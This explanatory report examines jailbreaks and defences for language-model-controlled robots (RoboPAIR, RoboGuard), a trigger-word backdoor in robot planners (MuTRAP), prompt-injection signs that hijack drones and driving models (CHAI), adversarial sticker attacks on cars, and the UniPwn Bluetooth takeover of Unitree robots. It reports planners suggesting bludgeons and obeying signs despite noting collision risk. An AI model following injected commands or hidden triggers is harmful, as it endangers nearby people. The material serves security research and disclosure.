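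The well-known 100% success rate represents 35 successes in 35 attempts on each system. Five attempts at the same task are not independent, but even if all 35 attempts were, the result would be compatible with a true rate of about 92%. This uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion, because disguised requests succeeded far more often than plain ones. Dolphins failed to refuse a plain request five times, all on the task of driving through a stop sign.

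The second row deserves more attention than the last because leaving out the harmful context worked nearly as well as RoboPAIR. The team asks whether automated attacks are necessary at all, and concludes that these robots are "fundamentally unaligned", meaning that their training does not reliably keep them from harmful acts even when nobody uses a sophisticated trick. But walking forward and sitting down on request are normal functions of a robot dog, and anyone with its remote control could make it do the same. Many of these successes show that the refusals protect nobody, but do not show that the attacker can do anything new.

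In some trials the attacker did gain something. The Jackal's planner searched its map, picked a spot near people as the best place for a bomb, and went beyond its instructions by suggesting that desks and chairs could be used as bludgeons. The team also attacked the Go2 with code built from the robot's own functions, and this worked in all 35 attempts. One of those functions switches off obstacle avoidance, after which the robot would walk into whatever was in front of it. Unitree had included this safety control among the functions the language model could operate. That part of the problem looks more like a software fault than a weakness in the model, since Unitree could remove the model's access to the function without retraining it.

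### The headline and the study

In the experiment, the self-driving system Dolphins received seven clips from a public collection of driving footage and wrote plans that would have been dangerous if a vehicle had followed them. No car was involved, so there were no brakes or collision sensors to intervene. The Independent reported that the researchers had bypassed the guardrails of systems "currently in use", including a self-driving system that someone could hack to make the car drive through crossings. The university had encouraged this reading in its announcement, *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots* (Wojcik, 2024), which called Dolphins a self-driving simulator and said that an attacker could make it speed through crosswalks.

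The two robots are stronger evidence. The Jackal carried out its plans in a university laboratory. For the Go2, the team counted an attempt as a success only if the robot physically performed the requested action. The team prepared the RoboPAIR requests on a computer, using OpenAI's model and a copy of Unitree's hidden instructions extracted from the robot, and then read them aloud into the app. The bomb tasks tested whether the robot would choose a place or make the delivery movements, so their success rate does not measure how often people would be injured.

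Robey and colleagues write that the technology does not yet pose "a truly catastrophic risk", because the three systems lacked the awareness and reasoning to do harm without targeted requests and particular circumstances. They add that an attacker would need physical access to the Jackal or the Go2. This is less reassuring now that other researchers have found flaws in the Bluetooth connection of Unitree's robots. How badly a robot could injure someone also depends on what it carries, and Robey points out that a version of the Go2 with a flamethrower was on sale for less than $10,000.

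### Who knew, and what changed

Before publication, the team sent its findings and a draft of the paper to NVIDIA, Clearpath Robotics, Unitree and leading AI companies. The paper doesn't give the date, so readers cannot compare the notice period with the 45 or 90 days that other finders allow. In the paper, the team thanks representatives of the three makers for discussing the work, and Wojcik says that the university was working with the makers on safety testing. The makers did not say publicly what they thought of the work. Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that they did not answer requests for comment from the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

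None of these accounts mentions a repair, a corrected version, a success rate measured after a change, a CVE number or a severity score. The Go2's voice assistant was the most obvious candidate for a CVE number because it was a feature of a product on sale. But the CVE Program's rule on bypassing inherently imperfect protections could have excluded it, since a model's tendency to refuse is such a protection. A severity score would not have sounded alarming either. Under CVSS 3.1, if the assessor treats the robot as a single system, an attack that requires physical access scores at most 6.8, a Medium, even with a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

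### Patching prompts or redesigning the robot

According to The Independent, the researchers wanted a total rethink of how such systems are made, instead of repairs to specific vulnerabilities. The paper's own argument is narrower. Blocking one wording leaves the others usable, and three quite different attack methods all worked on the same robots. A filter that checks only the words will also make mistakes, because a request to deliver a bomb is dangerous only if the robot is carrying one. Retraining is awkward too, because most robot companies rent a model from a supplier, which may not want to retrain it for one customer's machine.

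The team therefore asked for filters that set hard physical limits on a robot's actions and take its surroundings into account. It didn't ask companies to stop using language models in robots, and it accepted that stronger protection can make a machine less useful.

The same five researchers then built a defence that tests part of this argument. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a two-stage system that checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out.

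First, a second language model receives general safety rules, such as a ban on harming people, and the robot's current map of objects and places. It does not receive the user's request, so a deceptive story cannot influence it directly. It turns the general rules into specific ones for that scene, such as "never go to the place where the person is", and writes them in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. An ordinary program then checks the plan against those rules step by step. If the plan breaks a rule, the program replaces the plan with behaviour that complies.

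The team tested RoboGuard with a GPT-4o planner in simulated buildings and outdoor areas. They ran each of 70 harmful requests, based on the seven tasks from the Jackal study, in three kinds of surroundings, for a total of 210 trials per attack.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
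| RoboPAIR, adapted using RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | not tested | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted with a full view of RoboGuard and the map | not tested | 5.2% |

On a real Jackal robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when the robot had no protection and with none when RoboGuard was running. The robot could still complete the ten harmless tasks with RoboGuard on. In one trial, the robot was told to find a person and run into them. RoboGuard let it explore because nobody was on the map yet. As soon as a person appeared, RoboGuard added a rule against approaching them.

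These results support the argument against patching prompts. RoboGuard has no list of forbidden wordings, yet it stopped most attacks by someone who had studied it. The results give less support to the call for a total rethink, because the planner underneath was unchanged and just as easy to fool.

RoboGuard's guarantee is also limited. The team proves that the final plan will always obey the specific rules, but a language model writes those rules and can leave one out. In some trials, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before writing the rules, RoboPAIR's success rate in the office setting rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The system also needs an accurate map, so an attacker who deceives the robot's cameras, for example by planting a sign, may get around it. The logic also deals poorly with speed and momentum,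 which are very important when a heavy machine is close to a person.

The abstract's claim of a reduction to "below 3%" leaves out the best-informed attacker, who succeeded in 5.2% of trials. The evidence that RoboGuard does not make robots less useful comes from ten harmless tasks, too few to show how often it would obstruct an owner in a year of ordinary use. The same people designed the attack and the defence, so an independent test would be stronger evidence than more of their own results.

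### Attacks after 2024

The 2024 success rates come from older models: GPT-3.5 in the Go2, GPT-4o in the Jackal and an adapted version of the OpenFlamingo model in Dolphins. A buyer cannot use them to predict how a robot with a current model would respond. However, the RoboGuard trials showed that the attack still worked on an unprotected GPT-4o planner in 2025. Since then, researchers have also found attacks that depend less on persuading a model to accept requests it would otherwise refuse.

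One of them, Blindfold, breaks a harmful goal into a series of instructions that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) lists it among the newer automated attacks. A filter that checks one instruction at a time is likely to miss the danger, which strengthens the Pennsylvania team's argument that a defence must consider the robot's surroundings and the likely outcome.

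Other attacks target vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce the robot's movements directly, without a written plan. Jones and colleagues, including several of the Pennsylvania researchers, attacked such models in 2025. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* reports that added text could make commonly used models produce any action in their range, and that the effect often lasted over many steps. RoboGuard needs a plan to inspect, so it is poorly suited to these models. Protection would have to come from limits on the movement itself. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* describes one such method, which uses a mathematical boundary called a control barrier function to keep a robot from hitting objects, regardless of the model's commands.

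### A backdoor planted during training

A jailbreak requires the attacker to find a deceptive request while the robot is in use. With a backdoor, the attacker tampers with the model beforehand so that a chosen word sets off harmful behaviour. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) calls backdoors the more insidious threat because the model behaves normally until that word appears.

Researchers at Binghamton University demonstrated such an attack on robot planners in work accepted for IROS 2026, a large robotics conference. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) assume that a robot company rents a general language model and uses a soft prompt to adapt it to a task such as kitchen work. A soft prompt is a small set of learned numbers that accompanies every request and steers the model's answers. The attacker either supplies the training examples for the soft prompt or has access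 to the training itself. This lets them train the soft prompt to make the model respond to a trigger word with a harmful plan, without changing the rented model or the robot's hardware.

That is a demanding assumption, and the attacker must also get the trigger word into a request once the robot is in use. The assumption is realistic if a company buys training data or a finished adaptation from a supplier it has not checked. It does not cover a stranger who says a trigger word to a robot that has not been tampered with.

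The team tested seven openly available models with two trigger words each. The attack scored between 97.3% and 100%, and requests without a trigger almost never produced the harmful steps. Unlike the usual attack success rate, this score gives partial credit for each harmful step that appears in the plan. In the main example, two of the three steps, finding a knife and picking it up, could belong to any recipe. Even so, a score of 97.3% on three-step plans means that at least about 92% of them contained all three steps, so the high scores are not mainly due to partial credit.

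MuTRAP also allows many trigger words in one model, which makes the backdoor harder to detect. With ten triggers chosen by an optimisation method, even the least effective scored 97.5%, and an ordinary word in the trigger's place caused harmful behaviour 2.5% of the time. When the researchers picked the triggers by hand, ordinary words caused harmful behaviour 71.6% of the time, so a poorly designed backdoor could endanger a household without further action by the attacker.

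An owner might not notice the tampering. In a household simulator, the five models tested completed slightly more of their ordinary tasks on average after the attack than before it. Success rates on some individual tasks changed much more, however. One model's rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% for working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% for watching television.

The team also ran a harmful plan on a real robot arm mounted on a wheeled base. When a request to serve an apple included a trigger word, the arm picked up a toy knife and brought it down on a toy hand. This shows that a robot can carry out the plan, but the paper gives no success rate for physical trials. The team did not test proprietary models or industrial or medical tasks. The planner was the researchers' own, so there was no vendor to warn or product to fix.

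### A second model as judge

At the same conference, the Binghamton group presented *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence that uses a separate language model to judge each step of a plan before the robot takes it. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room and keeps a record of what has happened to the others. The record is needed because steps that look harmless can add up to a harmful plan, such as putting somebody's medicine in a box and later throwing the box away.

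To test PROTEA, the researchers took 750 ordinary household plans from a simulator and inserted harmful behaviour into copies of them, sometimes scattering the harmful steps among harmless ones. They tried six language models as judges. When the judges read each whole plan at once, the best model caught 95.5% of the harmful plans and the worst caught 50.7%. PROTEA's step-by-step method considerably improved the three weaker judges.

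It made the three stronger judges worse. With Grok-3-mini, the best judge, the share of harmful plans caught fell from 95.5% to 94.6%, and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 92.9% to 68.9%. The model had begun to flag acts such as walking towards a bin or discarding clean towels. False alarms would make up a larger share of alarms in a real home, where hardly any plans are malicious. An owner whose robot keeps stopping for no reason may well switch the judge off. Shiqi Zhang, who worked on both papers, described PROTEA to Popular Science as "reasonably accurate", which is fair for some of the judges but overstates the accuracy of others.

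PROTEA's results also don't show how well it would stop MuTRAP. The test plans were ordinary ones with harmful steps inserted, not the output of a planner with a backdoor. Their six categories of harm include fire, poisoning and injury to animals, but no direct attack on a person with a knife. PROTEA also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and has an accurate description of the room, and RoboGuard relies on much the same assumption. A company that got both its planner and its judge from one compromised supplier would have no trustworthy model to check the plans, and would need a limit on the arm's force or reach that no language model can change.

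## Cars and drones misled by signs and road markings

An attacker can mislead a car or a drone through its cameras without touching the vehicle or breaking into its software. When researchers tried published attacks on the sign recognition of four recent car models on sale, most of the attacks failed, but two hid a stop sign from one car every time. A newer attack, which uses signs carrying written commands, has worked on photographs, in simulators and on a small robotic vehicle, but its developers did not test it on any car sold to the public.

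### Patterns and written commands

Most cars that recognise signs use a neural network trained on pictures of them. The network uses the pixels to calculate a score for each type of sign it was trained to recognise, then picks the type with the highest score. It relies on statistical regularities in its training pictures, which need not be the features a person would look at. An attacker can therefore use a computer to search for a pattern of patches that lowers the score for "stop" or raises the score for something else. The result looks like graffiti or a badly printed sign to a passer-by. Such a pattern can make the car miss a real sign, detect one that isn't there, or mistake one sign for another.

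The second mechanism needs a vision-language model, which takes pictures and a written question and answers in text. Designers want these models in vehicles because they can cope with situations missing from their training data, such as a road worker holding up a handwritten board. But the models are vulnerable to prompt injection, which let a false notice mislead the hypothetical delivery robot. Researchers have also used it against a home assistant, through calendar invitations. An ordinary sign recogniser is immune to prompt injection because it can only choose from a fixed list of signs.

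A model that can be misled by written text may still resist meaningless patterns. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such a pattern on a vision-language model that was choosing a roof for a drone to land on. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture caused the wrong choice 10% of the time, and one covering 64% did so only 40% of the time. They suggest that reasoning in steps protects the model from patterns, but that written text can mislead the reasoning itself.

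### The CHAI tests

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", or AI that controls a physical machine. The team, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, used one language model to propose short commands and tested them on the model under attack. A second program then searched for the most effective colours. The attacker needs no access to the vehicle's software, but must know the instructions its designers gave the model and be able to test signs on that model beforehand. The sign's appearance mattered a good deal. In one street scene, a one-word sign had no effect, but the same word in different colours made the model drive on.

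The main experiments covered three tasks:

- In the drone landing, the model looked at pictures from a simulator and chose between an empty roof and a crowded one with the attacker's sign on it.
- In the driving test, it answered a list of questions from DriveLM, a research system for automated driving, about six photographs taken around a car. The photographs came from a public collection, and the team inserted the sign digitally.
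- In the tracking test, a research system for drones called CloudTrack searched simulated streets for a police car. The attacker put false lettering on a civilian one.

An attempt counted as a success if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The team tested GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download. The team designed each sign using one set of pictures and then tried it on new ones.

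| Test | GPT-4o, original pictures | GPT-4o, new pictures | InternVL, new pictures | InternVL, new pictures, no sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 72.8% | 71.4% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Driving | 81.8% | 81.9% | 51.3% | 33.1% |
| Tracking | 92.0% | 91.0% | 66.5% | 15.0% |

As the last column shows, InternVL chose the attacker's action in a third of the driving pictures with no sign in them, so the sign accounts for only about 18 percentage points of its 51.3%. GPT-4o rarely made these mistakes without the attack (2.1% in the new driving pictures and never in the other two tests), so the attack caused nearly all of its errors.

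Press accounts such as The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* give 68.1% for the drone landing and 81.8% for driving. The driving figure matches the paper's results. The landing figure appears in the paper's introduction, but the results table gives 72.8%, so 68.1% is probably left over from an earlier version. The 95.5% quoted for tracking seems to be left over too. The difference between the two landing figures is smaller than the uncertainty the team reports.

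The description of the driving test is more misleading than the numbers. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports "81.8% success on driverless cars", but that figure counts a model's answers about photographs. The model was a general-purpose one, used without further training. A company that builds a driverless car would train its own model for the task. The team says such training doesn't by itself remove the weakness, which is plausible, but it did not test how much the training would help.

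Two further tests involved movement. In a continuous simulated flight, a drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to a debris-strewn roof in 92% of runs when there was one. The team also placed printed signs in front of a small robotic car in a university corridor. GPT-4o gave the dangerous command 4.3% of the time without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on another small vehicle, and 92.5% with the sign standing nearby. For InternVL, the corresponding rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. In one case, GPT-4o's output stated that driving forward could cause a collision, but still gave that command because the sign suggested it was safe.

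The corridor test shows that the attack still works after printing, in poor light and through an ordinary camera, but not how it would affect a full-sized car with radar and an emergency brake that operates independently of the model. The paper names no road-vehicle manufacturer that the team notified or whose product it tested. A notice on the website of Azerbaijan's computer emergency response team nevertheless announced that an *AI-based vulnerability has been identified in modern vehicles*. The notice describes simulated driving, identifies no affected make or model, and gives no severity score. Its advice to keep a hand on the controls is sensible, but owners cannot tell from the notice whether it applies to their car.

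Burbano and colleagues are sceptical of the simplest defences. A vehicle could obey only text from authenticated sources, but a public street has no fixed list of people entitled to give directions. If it ignored all text, it would miss a road worker's sign warning of a hole. The researchers conclude that the vehicle must judge whether an instruction makes sense given its surroundings and task. This is more a goal than a method, and it depends on the model making the same kind of judgement that failed in the corridor.

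### Earlier warnings about cars

The older warnings mostly concern patterns. For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. An image classifier misread it as a sign of their choosing in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. But this research classifier only had to name the sign, while a car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised that objection, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) confirms that the leading detectors of the time withstood the altered signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system in a car.

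Also in 2019, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, which describes how stickers on the road made Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steer into the lane for oncoming traffic. The same team had broken into the car's software and steered it with a wireless gamepad. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla said that an update had fixed the flaw that allowed gamepad steering, but called the sticker attack unrealistic. Its reason, quoted in the South China Morning Post, was that a driver can override Autopilot at any moment with the wheel or the brakes, and should always be ready to. Tesla praised the work but ruled that the report did not qualify for a reward under its bug bounty, as InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports.

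Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* agreed with Tesla that the lane attack was outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. Tesla repaired a software fault but declined to treat a model weakness as a security matter, although that weakness could have put the car in front of a lorry.

The security company McAfee published a similar finding in February 2020. A small piece of tape on a 35 mph sign made the cameras in 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X cars read it as 85, and the cruise control sped the cars up, according to MIT Technology Review. McAfee told Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye, which made the camera system, on 3 October, more than four months before publication. Neither company planned to fix the existing cars. Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera handled such signs. It also argued that a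 person could have misread the sign, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*.

McAfee itself made only modest claims about the danger. Its researchers called the test "highly academic" and said that newer Model S cars no longer used the Mobileye camera, according to Fox Business' *Tesla Model S tricked into accelerating 50 mph by security researchers*. The trick worked only if the driver switched on the assistance function in a particular sequence around the altered sign. One of the researchers told Fortune (2020) that it was "quite improbable" that anyone would use it before cars became truly autonomous.

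Mobileye repeated its argument in response to fake signs that a team from Ben-Gurion University projected from a drone. Showing a sign for a tenth of a second was enough to fool the system, though many people would have missed it. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reports that Mobileye still denied this was spoofing, because it defines spoofing by how a human would interpret the same input.

This argument is partly right, because a convincing false speed limit sign also endangers human drivers, and no camera maker can prevent someone from putting one up. But a driver who misread a 35 as an 85 on a suburban street would probably doubt the reading, while the 2016 cars accepted it. The makers' stronger argument, that an attentive driver will correct the mistake, doesn't hold when the driver has stopped paying attention or the car has no driver.

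### Published attacks on four recent cars

Each of these demonstrations involved one system or one maker's cars, and a team that finds a car it can fool has more reason to publish than one that doesn't. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested other people's attacks on several cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at NDSS 2025, a leading security conference. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the makers, they do not say which four, or which results belong to which car.

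Carmakers keep their recognition software secret, so an attacker designs a pattern on a publicly available model and hopes that it also works on the car. The team made patterns on two public models using RP2, SIB and FTE, the three published methods that had achieved such a transfer in the physical world. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs (one did both), which made 30 combinations of pattern, car and sign. The researchers drove each car past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in bright sunshine. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign to the driver.

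It failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods.

| Method | Transfer rate in its original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
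| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Laboratory success rates did not predict which method would work best. FTE had the highest rate and had previously fooled an unidentified commercial car, but it fooled none of the cars in these tests. RP2, the method behind the 2017 stickers, had the lowest rate but fooled one car in all three attempts. The team's version of FTE succeeded 98.7% of the time on a public model, compared with 98.8% for the original, so a poor reconstruction is unlikely to explain its failure.

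The team tested each combination in only three drives, so no single combination proves much. Three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. The pattern across all 30 combinations is more convincing. The team also estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands, and the team tested at most one model from each.

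### How remembering a sign weakens an attack

Wang and colleagues looked for a reason for the low rate and found that some cars keep signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Depending on the type of sign, they removed it from the display or began to show it only after passing its position.

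An attacker who wants to hide a sign from a car that remembers signs must succeed during the whole approach, since one clear view is enough for the car to store the sign. If the approach contains *m* periods in which the car could store the sign, and the attack works in each with probability *x*, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is *x*ᵐ. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a false sign, because one success is enough, so the chance is 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ. With five periods and a 50% chance in each, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the false-sign attack succeeds 97% of the time.

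The researchers recalculated the results of published hiding attacks in this way, at ordinary road speeds. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, RP2 fell from an average of 56.8% to 6.6%, FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%. The figure for false signs made with the SIB method was 87.6%. Reporting only the average across video frames can therefore greatly overstate the danger of one attack and understate that of another.

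The formula treats the periods as independent, but a sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres is quite likely to fool it again at 18, so the hiding attack may be easier than the formula suggests. The results for the individual cars also fit the explanation poorly, because the one car without this memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that missed stop signs had the memory. Memory is probably part of the reason for the low success rate, as the team cautiously says, but differences between the cars' recognition models must matter too.

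However, a car at 5 mph takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres before the sign, while at 30 mph it takes less than four. The slow parking-roof test therefore gave the cars several times as many chances to identify the disguised sign correctly as they would have on a road, so some of the 28 failed attempts to mislead them might have succeeded at normal speed.

### From a laboratory rate to a danger on the road

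On this evidence, a high success rate on a research model shows that a kind of attack is possible, but it is very weak evidence about any particular car. Results on a research model can also make a car look safer than it is, as RP2's did. Only a test on the car itself can show whether it is vulnerable, and even Wang and colleagues measured only a symbol on a display. For someone to be hurt, the driver or the automation must also be relying on the system to detect the sign, traffic must be crossing, and everyone must fail to brake in time.

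The same caution applies to the CHAI figures, but rates from single pictures could understate the risk to a vehicle that acts on one bad reading. A written command resembles a false sign more than a hidden one, since the attacker may need the vehicle to obey only once. In the simulated landing, the attack's success rate was 72.8% for single pictures and 92% for complete flights, though the scenes differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. A vehicle that required several consistent readings before acting would be harder to fool.

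Wang and colleagues told all four makers about their results, including the maker of the car that missed stop signs, but they do not report that any maker fixed the problem. Because of the anonymity agreement, owners of the five popular models cannot find out whether theirs is the one that may miss an altered stop sign.

### What a maker must do with such a report

UN Regulation 155, which makes managing cyber risk a condition for approving new vehicle types, applies in the European Union, Japan and a number of other countries, but not in the United States. Most companies assess the risks with the ISO/SAE 21434 method. The regulation also requires carmakers to monitor new attacks after sale, respond within a reasonable time to those that need it, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. If the authority finds the response inadequate, it can demand a remedy or withdraw the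 certificate that the carmaker needs for new approvals.

The regulation sets no deadline in days and does not require the maker to tell the public. It is also unclear whether the regulation covers a sticker on a sign. It defines cyber security as protection against cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and its list of threats deals mainly with servers, communications, updates, and the data and code in the vehicle. But the maker must also consider any other relevant risk, which seems to include a pattern computed to defeat a camera system. A maker would have trouble justifying a decision to ignore a demonstration on its own car.

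US law covers security flaws in vehicles under the same recall rules as other defects. A manufacturer must recall vehicles if they have a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It must inform the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of deciding that such a defect exists. It must also notify owners and provide a free remedy, which may be a software update. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall itself.

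No numerical threshold defines an unreasonable risk. In draft guidance from 2016, NHTSA proposed to consider how much expertise, inside knowledge and equipment an attack requires, how long the opportunity lasts, and how long ago someone discovered the flaw. An altered stop sign is a mixed case. Designing the pattern takes an expert, but anybody can print it afterwards, and the altered sign may stay in place for days. However, an attentive driver can see the junction, and the pattern may work on only one model of car.

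Carmakers can recall vehicles before anyone is injured. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in 2015 after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with its Full Self-Driving Beta software, partly because, even without an attack, they might not stop fully at stop signs or respond properly to changes in the speed limit.

No maker is confirmed to have recalled cars because someone could deliberately make them misread a sign. McAfee's warning led to no plan to change the affected cars, and Wang and colleagues mention no recall of the car that missed stop signs. NHTSA publishes recall notices by make and model, but an owner checking for a recall of that car would have to look up all five candidates.

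## Unitree robots: a takeover that could spread by Bluetooth

In September 2025 three security researchers, Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov, published an attack they called UniPwn on four robot models from the Chinese company Unitree. It worked on the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. It let anyone within Bluetooth range gain root access, which is full administrative control of the robot's operating system. The researchers warned that one compromised robot could take over others.

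The attack exploits ordinary software faults in the robots' Wi-Fi set-up rather than deceiving a trained model. Unitree could fix these faults with an update. An attacker with root access does not need to jailbreak the Go2's voice assistant, because the robot will carry out commands that bypass the language model.

### How the Wi-Fi set-up let strangers in

A new robot has no network connection, so the owner's phone sends it the name and password of the local Wi-Fi over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. Many household devices work this way. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes three mistakes in Unitree's version of this setup process.

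The phone encrypts its messages, but Unitree had written the same encryption key into every robot, so anyone who extracted it from one could send messages that the others would accept. The robot then checked whether the sender was authorised, but the check relied on a fixed word that was also the same on every robot. The robot passed the network name and password to a program running as root without checking them for commands. An attacker could put commands in those fields, and the robot would run them when it tried to connect.

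Alias Robotics, the Spanish company behind the RVSS scoring system, found the same weakness when it tested a G1, according to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*. This confirmation is useful but not fully independent, because the company's founder, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, wrote a short conference paper with Makris and Finisterre.

The shared key could also let the attack spread from robot to robot. Every robot has a Bluetooth radio, and a captured one already holds the key and the word that the next robot will accept. A program on the first robot could search for others nearby, send them the same messages and copy itself to them, without an internet connection or further help from the attacker. Because the robots walk, they could also carry the attack well beyond the range of the attacker's transmitter.

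AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the group that assigned the flaw's CVE number, describes how this might happen at a hostage scene or during bomb disposal, both reported uses of Unitree robots. In this scenario, someone at the scene takes over the robot and walks it back towards the others. Neither AHA! nor IEEE Spectrum reports a test in which one robot infected another, and the finders' published demonstration only restarted a robot. That one robot could infect another is still a strong inference, since the second would receive the same messages as the first.

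### From first contact to an update that fixed nothing

Most of the dates below come from the advisory by AHA! (Austin Hackers Anonymous), and the entry for Makris's post comes from IEEE Spectrum.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May | The finders contact Unitree by email and through a public page for its software |
| July | Makris posts the shared encryption key on X |
| 20 July | Unitree indicates that a fix may take years |
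| 20 September | The finders publish the attack |
| 26 September | AHA! publishes CVE-2025-35027, and MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, publishes three related entries |
| 29 September | Unitree replies in public |
| 7 October | AHA! confirms that recent updates do not fix CVE-2025-35027 |

The researchers waited 129 days before publishing the attack, longer than the 45 days CERT/CC allows or the 90 Project Zero allows. But Makris had released the key two months earlier, which gave others a head start on part of the attack.

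Accounts of Unitree's response differ. The finders' report, as quoted by PC Gamer, says Unitree provided "no acknowledgment or remediation timeline". According to AHA!, Unitree replied that a fix might take years, and IEEE Spectrum reports "some back and forth" before the company stopped answering in July. Unitree evidently did acknowledge the report, so the finders overstated that part of their complaint, but an estimate of "years" gave them little reason to keep waiting.

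In its statement of 29 September, Unitree wrote that "some users" had discovered vulnerabilities, that it had "immediately" begun to address them, and that most of the fixes were complete and would soon arrive in updates. "Immediately" is hard to reconcile with a first contact in May. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports that the company also said its robots work offline by default, but this doesn't stop an attack over Bluetooth. At the time of AHA!'s finding eight days later, owners still had no update to install that would close the hole. That doesn't show that Unitree lied about its progress, since it had only promised the updates soon.

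The CVE record lists no fixed version. It lists Go2 software up to 1.1.8 and G1 software up to 1.4.4 as vulnerable, but those are only the newest versions that AHA! lists as tested. The limits may lead owners of robots with newer software to think they are safe.

Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to disable Bluetooth, but few owners could disable Bluetooth. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," he told IEEE Spectrum.

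The finders also tried to warn Nottinghamshire police, in the United Kingdom, who had begun testing a Go2. Makris said the finders would have told the force about the flaw before going public, but it ignored their attempts to make contact. This account comes only from the finders. If it is right, the force lost the chance to keep its robot away from strangers' Bluetooth devices until a fix arrived.

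### What the score of 7.3 leaves out

AHA! gave CVE-2025-35027 a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.3, which is High. According to the published vector, the attacker must be close by (AV:A), the attack is simple (AC:L), it requires a basic login (PR:L) but no help from the owner (UI:N), and it stays within the security authority of the flawed component (S:U). It causes a high loss of confidentiality (C:H) and integrity (I:H) and no loss of availability (A:N). With the weights from the CVSS formula, the calculation is:

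- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.07
- Combined loss = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 1 = 0.8064
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.8064 = 5.18
- Base score = 2.07 + 5.18 = 7.25, which rounds up to 7.3

Two of the values are questionable. The first is based on the condition that the attacker must be an authenticated user. AHA! itself calls this condition "somewhat misleading", because anyone who has the shared key and the fixed word counts as authenticated. If the assessor records that the attack needs no privileges, the fourth number in the first line rises from 0.62 to 0.85.

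The second is availability. A rating of "none" is difficult to defend, because an attacker with root access can switch the robot off and the finders' demonstration restarted it. Rating the loss of availability "high" changes the combined loss to 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.9148.

| Assumptions | Exploitability | Impact | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic login, no loss of availability (as published) | 2.07 | 5.18 | 7.25 | 7.3 |
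| No login, no loss of availability | 2.84 | 5.18 | 8.01 | 8.1 |
| No login, high loss of availability | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.71 | 8.8 |

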